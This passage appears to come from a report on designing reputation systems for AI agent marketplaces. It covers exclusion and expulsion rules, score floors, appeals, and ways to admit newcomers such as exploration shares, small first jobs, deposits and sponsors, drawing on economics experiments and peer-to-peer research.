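A restriction can also apply to a single role. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report one another's violations, and an agent whose reports prove false can no longer trigger an investigation with its report alone. A new agent has a reporting score of 2/3, exactly the minimum needed to do so. One false report lowers the score to 1/2. If every false report counts once, two valid reports bring it back to 2/3.

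Forfeiture comes last because it takes something the agent already owns. A poor average score isn't enough evidence, since it doesn't show which job justified the penalty. The operator should hold the money until the appeal period ends.

### Why agents would bother to exclude others

Excluding a defector takes effort, and everyone else benefits too, so each agent might leave the work to others. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) models when agents would exclude defectors anyway. Each member of a group can contribute 1 to a pot, which triples before the members share it equally. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of its contribution, so it would do better by defecting. Some contributors are also excluders, which give up a certain amount for each defector they keep from sharing the pot.

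In a group of one excluder and four defectors, the excluder contributes 1, shuts out the other four and keeps the whole pot of 3, gaining 2 before the cost of excluding them. The defectors get nothing. If excluding each defector costs less than 0.5, the excluder does better than they do, so excluders can spread even where almost everybody defects. An agent that fines defectors still shares the pot with them, so it has lost 0.4 before paying to impose any fines.

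Contributors that never exclude anyone could still undermine the system, because they avoid the loss in payoff that comes with excluding others. But when they become common, some groups have no excluder and must share their pots with any defectors. If the loss from excluding is small enough, excluders then have the higher average payoff, so occasional defectors keep excluders in the population. In the version with fines, occasional defectors gradually reduce the number of punishers, and defection eventually takes over.

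The result depends on small groups and easy detection. With ten members instead of five, the result holds only if a lone excluder gives up less than 0.22 for each defector it excludes. If spotting defectors takes effort, contributors that leave the monitoring to others do better, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

Excluders profit by sharing with fewer members, which also endangers honest agents. If all five members contribute, each receives 3 from a pot of 15. If four of them then shut out the fifth, each of the four receives 3.75. In preliminary simulations by Sasaki and Uchida, agents that also excluded contributors for failing to exclude defectors often declined relative to ordinary excluders and cooperators, but operators should not rely on this. Dasgupta and Musolesi warn that competition for partners can likewise lead agents to punish cooperative rivals to look better by comparison.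 Agents that gain from an exclusion should therefore not decide it alone.

Members can also pool resources to exclude others jointly. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, found that individual exclusion did better than joint exclusion, except when excluders also shut out members that did not help with exclusion. Both forms of exclusion did better than the corresponding form of punishment.

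### What people did when they could expel one another

*Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) tested collective expulsion with 128 students in groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, each player received 10 experimental dollars and decided how many to put into a common account. Each dollar in the account paid 0.20 dollars to every member. Each player therefore earned 32 dollars per period if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed.

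In the games with expulsion, players saw what each member had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved to a second group for the rest of the game and received only 5 dollars per period. Each player who had voted for the expulsion paid 0.25 dollars.

Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 per cent of the allowance in the first period to 8 per cent in the last. When the same players could then expel one another, contributions began at 83 per cent and approached 98 per cent by period 12. Average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four games without it.

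The groups achieved this with 32 expulsions, fewer than three per game. Players who received some votes but not enough to be expelled tended to contribute more in the next period, so the votes also worked as a warning.

The voting rule protected high contributors. About 18 per cent of votes went against players who had contributed more than average, but no group expelled a high contributor. In earlier experiments where individuals could fine one another, between a fifth and a third of the fines went to the highest contributors. The difference suggests that a market should not let one hostile member expel another.

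However, 17 of the 32 expelled players had contributed something in their last period before expulsion, giving about 6 dollars on average. The standard for avoiding expulsion also rose as the group improved. A player who contributed 8 dollars was more likely to attract expulsion votes when the average was 9.5 than when it was 8. A market that removes its lowest-ranked agents has the same problem, because some agent will always rank last however well everyone behaves, but a fixed minimum standard avoids it.

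Expelled players also had no good way to show that they had changed. Contributing in the second group could be profitable only if at least six members contributed, and no second group had six members. Their low contributions there are poor evidence of how they would have behaved if the main group had taken them back.

Contributions collapsed in the final period, when no vote would follow. Exclusion is a weak threat to an agent that is about to leave, which is the main reason to require a stake as well. In a follow-up experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel others only after round 5 of 15. One version added a vote on punishment after round 10, which raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

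Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups that evaluated candidates by reputation. Cooperation lasted when every member had to approve a candidate, but not when anyone could join. However, requiring unanimous approval can wrongly exclude many cooperators. If eight members each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a cooperative candidate, at least one will object in 34 per cent of cases. If it took four objections to exclude a candidate, the group would reject a cooperator in only about 0.04 per cent of cases. Either rule would almost always exclude a defector if each member recognised one 90 per cent of the time.

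A rule requiring several objections may therefore keep out nearly all defectors with far fewer wrongful exclusions. But if all eight members rely on the same faulty record, they will all object to the same cooperators, and requiring several objections won't prevent those wrongful exclusions.

### A published floor with rising penalties

A score floor sets the same minimum for every agent and requires no vote. Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose one in *AgentCity* for a market that runs on blockchain contracts. Every agent starts with a score of 0.5. After each job, the market replaces the score with a weighted average of the old score and the latest result. A low score weakens an agent's bids and reduces its pay by up to a quarter. Penalties for misconduct begin with a warning, followed by the loss of a deposit and then a freeze on the agent's activity. An agent whose score is below the floor can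 no longer take part in missions. Ruan and Zhang intend the consequences to accelerate as an agent's score approaches the floor.

This acceleration has to come from lost work and confiscated deposits, because the scoring formula alone would not produce it. If the old score has a weight of 0.9 and an agent that starts at 0.5 fails every job, its score falls to 0.45, then 0.405, then about 0.36. Each failure lowers the score by less than the one before.

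The same weight determines how many mistakes an honest agent can survive. With a floor of 0.4 and a weight of 0.9, an agent with a score of 0.95 stays above the floor until it fails nine jobs in a row. With a weight of 0.6, it drops below the floor after two failures in a row, and a newcomer would drop below it after one. An agent that fails one job in 20 by accident will fail two in a row after 420 jobs on average.

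An agent below the floor gets no jobs and therefore no results that could raise its score. The proposal includes a panel of at least five people who can lift a freeze. An operator who adopts the design should also let the panel correct scores.

Nobody has yet shown that the system works. Ruan and Zhang set out hypotheses for markets of 50 to 1,000 agents but report only small pilots with mock contracts, and their main experiments were still in progress. Those experiments replace the human panel with fixed decision rules, so they can't show how well people would handle appeals. The proposed deposits may also shut out honest agents. Ruan and Zhang calculate a deposit of about $376,000 for a high-risk mission worth $100,000, and acknowledge that only well-funded operators could afford it.

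### Setting the threshold

Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, 50 of them defectors. A test catches 90 per cent of the defectors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the cooperators. It excludes 45 defectors and about 48 cooperators. More than half of the agents it excludes would have cooperated, because the market has 19 cooperators for every defector. If 200 of the agents were defectors, the same test would exclude 180 defectors and 40 cooperators.

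Repeating the test makes the ratio much worse. After the first round, 5 defectors and about 902 cooperators remain. If the test's errors are independent between rounds, a second round removes four or five defectors and another 45 cooperators. An operator who screens the whole market every month will soon exclude almost only cooperators.

It is much better to use a second test only on flagged agents, before excluding them. If this test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it flags about 40 of the 45 defectors again, but only two of the 48 cooperators.

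Thresholds based on complaints need similar care. According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a fixed penalty for each complaint keeps an honest seller's reputation permanently below the maximum, because some complaints are false. The paper proposes penalising only complaints above the rate an honest seller would expect. It also makes penalties harsher for sellers with better reputations, since buyers check their listings less closely and catch less of their cheating.

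This protects honest agents on average, but an agent with few jobs can exceed the expected rate by bad luck. Suppose clients complain about 5 per cent of a cooperator's jobs and 30 per cent of a defector's, and the operator counts complaints over 20 jobs. A cooperator should expect one complaint. In the market with 950 cooperators and 50 defectors, different limits give these results:

| Complaints that lead to exclusion | Cooperators excluded | Defectors excluded |
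|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 251 | 50 |
| 3 or more | 72 | 48 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 45 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 38 |

The best limit depends on the relative harm of the two errors. In the task market, the two agents lose a total of 4 when a cooperator is refused, while the client loses 1 when it deals with a defector. If all agents would otherwise have the same number of dealings, a limit of five complaints gives the lowest total loss, and six is almost as good.

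That calculation treats the number of defectors as fixed, but a higher limit makes defection more attractive. An agent that knows the limit can cheat on some jobs and stay below it. The operator can assign smaller tasks or inspect more often after three complaints, and exclude the agent only after five.

### Refusing only when two signals agree

A client that has dealt with an agent before can compare its own experience with the agent's reputation. Under a rule called tolerant integrated reciprocity, the client refuses to cooperate only if the agent has defected against it and also has a bad reputation.

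Suppose each signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. A client that relies on reputation alone refuses 10 per cent of cooperators and accepts 10 per cent of defectors. A client that refuses an agent only when both signals count against it refuses 1 per cent of cooperators (0.1 × 0.1) and accepts 19 per cent of defectors (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In the market of 1,000, the client using both signals would refuse about 85 fewer cooperators and accept four or five more defectors.

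*Reputation or personal experience?*, by the researchers who devised the tolerant rule, reports simulations in which agents sometimes acted wrongly by mistake and observers sometimes misjudged them. The rule sustained cooperation under a wider range of assessment rules than strategies based on reputation alone, and its advantage was clearest when errors were frequent. It was especially robust when combined with standing, which makes sense because standing, unlike stern judging, does not penalise this tolerance.

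In practice, the errors may well overlap. A client's own complaint may be part of the reputation it consults, or the same faulty test may have produced both signals. An agent may also be bad at one kind of task, and fail every client that gives it that task, although it would do other work well. The benefit shrinks as the overlap grows:

| Signals used | Cooperators refused | Defectors accepted |
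|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 10% | 10% |
| Both, with independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Both, with identical errors | 10% | 10% |

Ruan and Zhang face this problem with automated evaluators, which may all run on the same language model. They estimate that the chance of detecting misconduct falls from about 81 to 48 per cent if the evaluators' errors are perfectly correlated. A client that wants two useful signals should leave its own reports out of the reputation score, and an operator should have different evaluators produce the two signals.

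The rule is also unsuitable for markets where the same agents rarely meet twice. A client with no personal experience of a defector would accept it despite its bad reputation, so the defector could cheat every client once. A small trial job or an independent audit could replace personal experience there.

### Ways back in

If reports expire, an excluded agent can return without having to find a client first. But the usual method of halving a report's weight at regular intervals is lenient towards the worst offenders. Suppose the market uses the beta score from earlier, halves the weight of every report each month and excludes agents with scores below 0.4. An agent with no good reports can return after one month if it has one bad report, after four months if it has eight, and after seven months if it has 64. A waiting period that grows in proportion to the number of confirmed offences would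 avoid this.

An agent on probation must behave better as well as wait. *MiniRep* (2026) describes a system that combines answers from several agents and gives less weight to those that have behaved suspiciously. It can restrict an agent for a cooldown of three tasks. The agent then regains influence by submitting enough adequate answers that do not trigger the detector. If the system cannot extract an answer from a response, it ignores the response but does not treat the failure as a sign of malice.

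Such a response still shortens the restriction by one task, so an agent could wait out the cooldown by submitting nothing usable, but it would then need acceptable answers to recover its full influence. A market for paid work could do the same by following a short suspension with a fixed number of small, supervised jobs. The market would have to guarantee these jobs, since few clients will offer them voluntarily.

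A market also needs appeals, because a wait or a probation is unfair to an agent that did nothing wrong. The reviewer should examine the disputed work, because looking at the score again would repeat the original error. A fee that the operator refunds to agents that win would discourage hopeless appeals, but it has to be low enough for agents that have just lost their income to afford. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should correct the record as well as restore access, or other clients will continue to refuse the agent.

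Kamei and Putterman's *Play it Again* (2016) examined whether permanent records trap people who could have reformed. Players who don't appreciate the value of a good reputation at first may acquire a bad one and then see no point in cooperating. In the lab experiment, players chose partners in a social dilemma that lasted a fixed number of rounds and then started again. Where cooperation was very profitable and information was good, players invested more in a cooperative reputation after restarts. They also began to defect earlier as a game neared its end.

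The expulsion experiment also supports this. In four sessions, players played two games with expulsion, and those expelled from the first began the second as full members. Contributions were higher in the second game in every session, and there were fewer expulsions.

Both experiments support giving agents a chance to apply what they have learned, but neither isolates the effect of forgiveness, because players also gained experience. The experimenters also decided when the restarts happened. An agent that can choose when to clear its record can cheat and then clear it, as in whitewashing.

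### When exclusion should be permanent

A temporary exclusion may be too weak if the market rarely catches cheats. In the task market, cheating a cooperator brings in 1 more than cooperating, and each round of exclusion takes away 2. If the market catches a share d of cheats and excludes them for k rounds, cheating fails to pay when

2dk > 1, which rearranges to k > 1/(2d).

If the market catches every cheat, a one-round exclusion is enough to deter an agent that values future rounds as much as the present one. If it catches 5 per cent, the exclusion must last more than ten rounds, and if it catches 1 per cent, more than 50. Deterring an agent that discounts the future takes a longer exclusion. At some point a permanent ban is simpler, and it may be the only exclusion long enough to work.

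A ban is also reasonable when one more offence would be disastrous. A client can recover from a badly done job, but perhaps not from an agent that empties its account, and no number of small successful jobs makes up for that risk. The expulsion experiment gives some support for bans, because having an irreversible penalty available raised average earnings for everyone, even though the groups seldom used it.

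Mistakes are far more serious under a permanent ban than under a suspension. If a market wrongly convicts an honest agent in one round out of 100, ten-round suspensions keep that agent out about 9 per cent of the time, while a permanent ban removes it for good after 100 rounds on average. A ban therefore needs much stronger evidence, such as a verifiable record of theft, and a right of appeal even if the agent otherwise has no right to return.

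Shutting out untrustworthy agents also requires names that are hard to replace. A banned agent can keep trading only by whitewashing, which means returning under a new name. If that is easy, the market will lose its record of what the agent did.

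## Letting in agents that have no record

When agents can't easily replace their names, clients have one less reason to distrust newcomers, but that alone gives them no reason to hire one. An updated appendix to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes this problem on the agent-work sites that appeared in early 2026, such as ClawGig and ClawTasks. New agents can join cheaply, the sites verify little, and their reputation systems are limited, so clients struggle to tell which agents are reliable until those agents have done a lot of work.

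### Why clients pass over probable cooperators

In the task market, a single dealing with a newcomer pays for a client that has no other partner when the chance p of cooperation is above one third. The bar is much lower if a good partnership can continue. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of another dealing after each successful one, so that a good partnership lasts 10 dealings on average and is worth 20. The client leaves a defector after one dealing, having lost 1, so the trial pays when

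20p − (1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

A client without alternatives should therefore try almost any agent, but most clients have alternatives. A partner whose record leaves no doubt is worth 2 per dealing. A newcomer that is 95 per cent likely to cooperate is worth 3 × 0.95 − 1 = 1.85 in the first dealing. If it cooperates, it will be worth 2 from then on, the same as the proven partner, so the client never recovers the 0.15 it expects to lose by trying the newcomer. A client with a proven partner will therefore rightly pass over any newcomer that is less than certain to cooperate.

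Refusing agents that have no record does little harm to the market's output while proven agents have time to spare, because they do the work instead. The harm grows as proven agents leave. If a tenth of them leave each round and clients accept no replacements, more than half are gone after seven rounds.

### How a shared record discourages trials

A newcomer has a better chance of being tried if it might turn out to be better than the agents clients already know. Suppose a client's proven partner is worth 2 per dealing, and a newcomer is equally likely to be excellent, worth 2.5, or poor, worth 1. The first dealing with the newcomer is then worth 1.75 on average, which is 0.25 less than a dealing with the proven partner. If the newcomer is excellent, the client can keep it for nine more dealings and gain an extra 0.5 each time, or 4.5 in total. Since the chance of this is one half, the expected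 gain is 2.25. This is more than the expected loss of 0.25 on the first dealing, so the client should run the trial.

That calculation assumes nobody else learns the result. If the result goes into a shared record, other clients will bid up an excellent newcomer's price by 0.5. The client that ran the trial then gains nothing from its discovery and is left with the expected loss of 0.25. Even if the price stayed the same, each client would do better to let another client run the trial.

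Pallais (2013) models this problem in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*. Workers stay in the market for two periods and firms for one. Hiring takes up a firm's time and money, and the whole market sees how a hired worker performed. A firm hires a beginner only if the beginner's expected output covers the cost of hiring. The market would be better off if firms hired some beginners at a loss, as long as the loss was smaller than the expected later benefit of finding out who is good. Beginners would be willing to cover the loss, but they can't accept a negative wage, post a bond or commit themselves to low pay later. This is true even if they know their own ability.

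An agent market can relax some of these limits. The operator could, for instance, give the first client an option to hire the newcomer for two more jobs at the original price. In the example, this option is worth 0.5 on average (two jobs, a gain of 0.5 on each, and an even chance that the newcomer is excellent). That is twice the expected loss from the trial, and the newcomer's record can stay public.

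### An experiment with first jobs

In 2010, Pallais tested the idea on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She invited data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job, and 3,767 of them asked for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of these at random and used the other 2,815 as a control group. She gave each hired worker who logged any work a public rating from one to five, based on speed, accuracy, punctuality and following instructions. Half of them also got a detailed comment on these points if their rating was four or five. The other half got at most a short, friendly comment of the kind usual on the site.

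Only 12 per cent of the inexperienced workers in the control group found any job in the next two months, and their average earnings, including those who found nothing, were about $10. Among inexperienced workers offered a job with an ordinary comment, 30 per cent found further work, and average earnings were $27. A job offer with an ordinary comment had no significant effect on workers who already had a record, but detailed comments raised the share of them who found work from 53 to 69 per cent and their average earnings from $101 to $187.

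The timing suggests that the ratings, rather than the hiring itself, helped workers find other jobs. While other employers could see that Pallais had hired a worker but could not yet see the rating, the worker was no more likely than the control group to find another job. In the week after the ratings appeared, the hired workers became more likely to find one. But a comment revealing that a well-rated worker had missed the deadline reduced that worker's later earnings by about $35.

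Pallais compared 74 job categories to test whether the new hires had simply taken jobs from other workers. Employment rose, and wages fell, in the categories the experiment had affected most, which suggests that they had not. She estimates that the benefit to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, but this estimate rests on more assumptions than the comparison between hired and unhired workers. Pallais registered the trial only in 2016, after the experiment, so the analysis can't be checked against a public plan made beforehand.

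Two findings about human data-entry workers should also apply to software agents in any market where clients read records. A single rated job can be enough to get a newcomer started, and skills tests are a poor substitute for it. The inexperienced workers had passed 2.7 of the site's tests on average and sent about 23 applications, but most still had no work. A test can show that an agent is able to do a job, but not that it will make the effort when someone is relying on it.

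A system that gives newcomers first jobs also has to allow for failures. About 18 per cent of the workers Pallais hired neither logged any hours nor returned the file, and 30 per cent of those who returned it got more than a third of the cells wrong.

### What a starting score can do

Raising every newcomer's starting score seems simpler, but it gives newcomers only limited help and could encourage other agents to abandon their records. Under the beta score, an agent with no reports has 0.5. If clients pick the agent with the highest score, starting at 0.8 instead helps a newcomer only against agents that score less than 0.8. If agents can change names freely, any agent that scores below the starting score also has reason to return under a new name. For example, an agent with seven good reports and two bad ones scores 0.73, and would do better to start again at 0.8.

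The starting score should therefore be accurate rather than generous. If 80 of the last 100 newcomers did their first job properly, the next newcomer should start at 0.8, as long as the operator keeps updating this figure as more newcomers arrive. A newcomer's own results should still change its score quickly. The formula (good reports + 4)/(all reports + 5) starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.67 after one failure.

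Some designs guarantee newcomers a score above zero, which can mean very little. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes ranking agents by how much other agents use them and how well they perform. The usage scores x satisfy

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v,

where P describes which agents call which others, v is a starting weight for each agent, and α lies between 0 and 1. Because every starting weight is positive, no newcomer's score can be zero. But suppose that 10,000 agents have equal starting weights and α is 0.85. An agent that nobody has called then has 0.0015 per cent of the total usage score. In a market with 1,000 interactions a day, allocated in proportion to these scores, it would wait 67 days on average for its first job. An attacker that registered another 10,000 names would meanwhile collect 7.5 per cent of the total score without doing any work. *Internet 3.0* also suggests giving higher starting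 weights to agents with certificates or verified identities, which makes the attack harder but leaves other newcomers even further behind.

*Anduin* (2026) avoids the attack by giving newcomers no score. It rates providers separately for each buyer, using payments made by that buyer's co-users, roughly those who have bought from the same providers. A new provider remains unrated until at least one co-user has adopted it. Invented buyers with no ties to real ones should therefore have little influence, but an honest newcomer still needs someone to buy from it while it is unrated. The paper suggests curated lists of approved providers for buyers that have no history, but these lists don't help the providers missing from them. Chishti and Oyinloye leave how new agents should build a first reputation to future research.

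### Reserving part of the work

An operator can reserve a fraction of interactions, called an exploration share, for agents with little or no record. If every client has to give one job in 20 to a newcomer, clients share the losses from these trials and none can leave the trials to others.

File-sharing networks have long given computers with no record a chance to be chosen. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a system that gives each computer a trust value based on others' experience of its files. New computers start at zero. When several computers offer the same file, the system normally chooses among them in proportion to their trust values, but 10 per cent of the time it picks one with a value of zero.

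In simulations of 20 honest computers, Kamvar and colleagues found that always choosing the most trusted source left one computer supplying nearly all the downloads it could. It was a different computer in each run, so its success owed more to an early lead than to quality. With proportional choice and the 10 per cent share, the busiest computer supplied 8 per cent of downloads, compared with an equal share of 5 per cent. Both rules suppressed fake files equally well.

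EigenTrust's reserved share can go to known cheats as well as newcomers, because both can have a trust value of zero. If five newcomers and 42 known cheats all offer a file, the newcomers together get 5/47 of the reserved 10 per cent, or about 1 per cent of the downloads. An agent market should keep the reserved share for agents without a record and exclude those with a bad one. A failed download does little damage, because the user deletes the file and tries another source. A botched payment or security audit can do far more, so trials in an agent market should involve jobs whose failure would not seriously harm the client.

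BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, reserves capacity in a different way. In *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, Cohen (2003) explains that each user's program uploads to a fixed number of others at a time, four by default. It chooses all but one of them because they are currently sending it the most data. It chooses the other, the "optimistic unchoke", regardless of what that user has sent, and picks a new user for this place every 30 seconds, which is long enough for the other side to respond at full speed. When an existing partner has sent nothing for a minute, the program stops favouring it, which often frees another place for a trial.

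Clients in the task market could also run more trials of newcomers when their usual partners fail or are busy. The alternative is then having no partner, so a newcomer is worth trying if its chance of cooperating is above one third. Directing newcomers to clients in this position greatly reduces what clients give up to run trials.

### How defectors use up trials

The optimistic unchoke lets a user take data without giving any back. Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, built a program that uploaded nothing and connected to as many others as it could find. It finished before an ordinary program in 12 of 15 public downloads, although they tried each download only once. They also ran experiments with about 300 downloaders:

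| Share of free-riders | Free-riders' average download time | Ordinary users' average download time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 seconds |
| 10% | 823 seconds | 872 seconds |
| 40% | 1,299 seconds | 1,290 seconds |
| 60% | 1,720 seconds | 1,581 seconds |

Free-riding stopped benefiting free-riders only when it had become so common that everyone's downloads took far longer. Some of their data came from users who had finished downloading and were giving the file away, so the reserved slot was not the only weakness. However, Locher, Moore and colleagues report in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* that their free-riding program, BitThief, reached high speeds even without such users.

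The trick works because each BitTorrent program records only its own exchanges, so a free-rider can get a trial from one partner after another. In the task market, a defector that did this with 200 clients would collect 600. With a shared record, clients could stop it after the first report. A shared record therefore makes clients less willing to run trials voluntarily, but it makes a compulsory exploration share much safer.

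### When there are more newcomers than trials

A market with 1,000 interactions a day and an exploration share of 5 per cent can run 50 trials a day. If 100 newcomers arrive each day and each needs 10 trials, they need 1,000 trials a day, which would take up every interaction in the market. With 50 trials, only five newcomers a day can finish, and 2,850 will be waiting after 30 days.

| Trials per newcomer | Trials needed per day | Share of all interactions | Newcomers that 50 trials can cover |
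|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 20% | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 50 |

How many trials a newcomer needs depends on how easily clients can tell cooperators from defectors. Suppose that 80 per cent of newcomers are cooperators, whose work passes inspection 95 per cent of the time. If defectors' work passes only 10 per cent of the time, one success raises the probability that a newcomer is a cooperator from 80 to 97 per cent. If defectors' work passes 70 per cent of the time, one success raises the probability to only 84 per cent, and clients need several more successes to be confident.

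Unless the differences are that small, giving 50 newcomers one trial each is a better use of the budget than giving five newcomers ten each. Pallais's results support this, since one rated job more than doubled the share of beginners who found work. Quick automatic tests beforehand could remove the agents that cannot do the job at all and leave more trials for the rest.

Clients' losses grow with the share of interactions used to try newcomers. A newcomer that is 80 per cent likely to cooperate is worth an average of 1.4 per interaction, compared with 2 for a proven partner, so a client loses an average of 0.6 per trial. With fifty trials a day, clients lose a combined 30, or 1.5 per cent of the 2,000 they would earn with proven partners. If all 1,000 daily interactions were trials, they would lose 30 per cent.

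Rationing by name also invites a Sybil attack. If the operator draws lots for the market's 50 trials and an attacker adds 900 names to the 100 honest newcomers, the honest newcomers get about five trials and the attacker gets about 45. By cheating in all of them, the attacker can collect about 135. The operator has to ration trials by owner, or require something from each name that an attacker would find hard to provide 900 times.

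*Holos* (2026), which describes a large system of language-model agents, reports more encouraging results. One excellent agent and one weak agent entered a simulated market halfway through. The weak agent's credit fell quickly, and the paper concludes that able newcomers can soon overtake mediocre established agents. But the simulation added only two newcomers, so it doesn't test how the system would handle a hundred a day or one owner entering under hundreds of names.

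### Judging strangers by how recent strangers behaved

A fixed exploration share can be too small when most newcomers are honest and too large when most are cheats returning under new names. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, propose that agents adjust their trust in strangers to recent experience. An agent counts how many services strangers have provided and how many they have consumed, and helps the next stranger with a probability equal to the ratio

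r = services provided / services consumed.

If r is 1 or more, it always helps. To give recent events more weight, it scales both counts before each update so that they add up to a constant (10 in the simulations).

Suppose both counts start at 5, so r is 1. If a stranger takes a service and gives nothing back, r falls to 5/6, or 0.83. After five such strangers it is 0.45, and after ten it is 0.24. It recovers about as fast. From 0.45, four services from strangers bring r back above 1.

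Feldman and colleagues tested the adaptive rule in a simulated population of 100 in which defectors changed their names after every transaction. Cooperation failed completely when agents always helped strangers. Always refusing strangers worked when agents shared their records, but not when each relied on its own experience, because no agent would help first. Even with shared records, refusal failed if the population did not already contain some unconditional cooperators. The adaptive rule worked both with shared records and with each agent's own experience. With shared records, it did as well as always refusing strangers until about a tenth of the population was leaving after each transaction.

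The rule's weakness is that it penalizes honest newcomers for what other newcomers have done. Ten cheats reduce the next newcomer's chance of a trial to about one in four. An established agent that wants to keep out competitors could send in the cheats itself, and would also profit from their cheating. An operator can limit the damage by keeping separate ratios for different kinds of newcomers, such as those with and without a verified owner.

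### Small first jobs

Small first jobs limit what a client can lose, and they also deter whitewashing, because a cheat that returns under a new name has to start with them again. In the task market, an honest newcomer whose first job is a fraction f of the normal size earns 2f instead of 2. With careers of ten rounds, a fee of 1.11 per name was enough to deter cheating, and a small first job has the same effect if

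2(1 − f) ≥ 1.11, which rearranges to f ≤ 0.44.

One first job at 44 per cent of normal size is therefore enough. An operator may want a longer sequence if it expects cheats to wait for a full-sized job, but honest newcomers then lose more:

| Size of first jobs | Cheat's average payoff if it defects in its first full-sized job | Honest newcomer's loss over ten dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Full size from the start | 3.0 | None |
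| One job at 10% | 1.6 | 9% |
| Four jobs at 10, 20, 40 and 80% | 1.2 | 25% |

An honest newcomer that wants only five dealings would lose half its earnings under the longest sequence. The lost work benefits no one else, whereas a market can return an entry fee to its members. Small jobs are the better choice where newcomers have little money or where clients need to check newcomers' competence, but they reveal less about the intentions of a patient defector.

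### Discounts and deposits

Newcomers could also offer a lower price. To match a proven partner, a newcomer that cooperates with probability p has to offer a discount of 2 − (3p − 1), or 3(1 − p). The discount is 0.15 for a newcomer that is 95 per cent likely to cooperate and 0.6 for one that is 80 per cent likely. An honest newcomer can easily afford either discount if it gains 2 from the deal.

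A defector can offer the discount even more easily, since it gains 3. A discount has to reach 1.11 to deter whitewashing, and competition will push it that high only if clients think newcomers have less than a 63 per cent chance of cooperating. Discounts can therefore persuade clients to try newcomers without doing much to keep cheats out. If an agent wants only a single deal, a discount of more than 2 is a warning sign, because only a defector would profit from offering it.

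Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, note that few new freelancers lower their first wage to make up for having no reputation. Their survey suggests this is because the freelancers are unsure of their own abilities and believe that employers take low wages as a sign of low quality.

A refundable deposit is better at separating honest newcomers from cheats, because only those found to have cheated lose it. Suppose a newcomer deposits 3, which goes to the client if the newcomer defects. The client then ends up with 2 whether or not the newcomer cooperates, and a defector gains nothing. But a client who receives good work can falsely claim the deposit and end up with 5. Pallais mentions the same danger with bonds in ordinary employment and adds that workers may be unable to afford one. Somebody other than the client should judge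 the work, and the client should receive no more than the 1 it lost. The market can keep the other 2. A newcomer that is 95 per cent likely to cooperate is then worth 1.9 to the client, so a discount of 0.1 makes up the difference.

### Sponsors

A newcomer without money may know an established agent or company that will vouch for it. On oDesk, workers could join an agency, a group usually run by an established worker who took part of the members' earnings. A member's profile showed the agency's average rating next to the member's own. Stanton and Thomas, cited by Pallais, found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. The advantage disappeared once clients could see ratings of a member's own work, as it should if the agency's name was only making up for a missing record. However, only 7 per cent of the low-paid workers Pallais hired belonged to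 an agency.

The sponsor's penalty determines how careful it will be. Suppose that it receives a tenth of the newcomer's earnings, which comes to 2 over ten dealings, and forfeits 10 if the newcomer cheats. It gains by vouching for the newcomer when

2p > 10(1 − p), which rearranges to p > 5/6, or 83 per cent.

With a penalty of 3, a newcomer would need a more than 60 per cent chance of cooperating to be accepted. A higher penalty protects clients better but shuts out more newcomers that would have cooperated.

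Sponsors may also vouch for agents they secretly control. A newcomer that accepts 100 jobs at once and cheats on all of them collects 300, so a penalty of 10 would not deter its sponsor. A newcomer limited to three open jobs can collect at most 9. The penalty has to apply to each newcomer separately, or a sponsor could bring in dozens of cheats and lose only 10. Even then, newcomers with no connections will need another way in, because sponsors can favour their friends or demand a large share of a newcomer's income.

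### Judging newcomers by similar agents

A client may be able to judge an unknown newcomer by what it knows about similar agents. *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2010) describes how agents can generalise from partners they know to unknown ones with similar features. The method is intended for short-lived groups, whose members do not have time to get to know one another. In an agent market, the features could include an agent's developer, underlying model and tools.

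The method is more reasonable for software than for people, because two copies of a program with the same model, instructions and tools will often behave alike. It is much weaker if the agents share only a developer or platform. It also rewards false claims, so the operator has to verify which model an agent runs on before letting clients rely on it.

A group of agents may never get the chance to disprove a bad first impression. Suppose that 100 small developers all produce agents that do 90 per cent of their jobs properly, and that clients judge each developer by its first ten jobs. By bad luck alone, about seven will have at least three failures. If clients then avoid those developers' agents, no new results will come in to correct the mistake. A large developer with thousands of jobs hardly faces this risk, so the method favours developers that are already well known.

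In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) let agents share their stereotypes. They show how an agent can use stereotyping to detect unwanted bias in the opinions it receives. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes* objects that earlier researchers concentrated on arguing that stereotypes work, and instead examines when they may or may not help an agent choose a seller.

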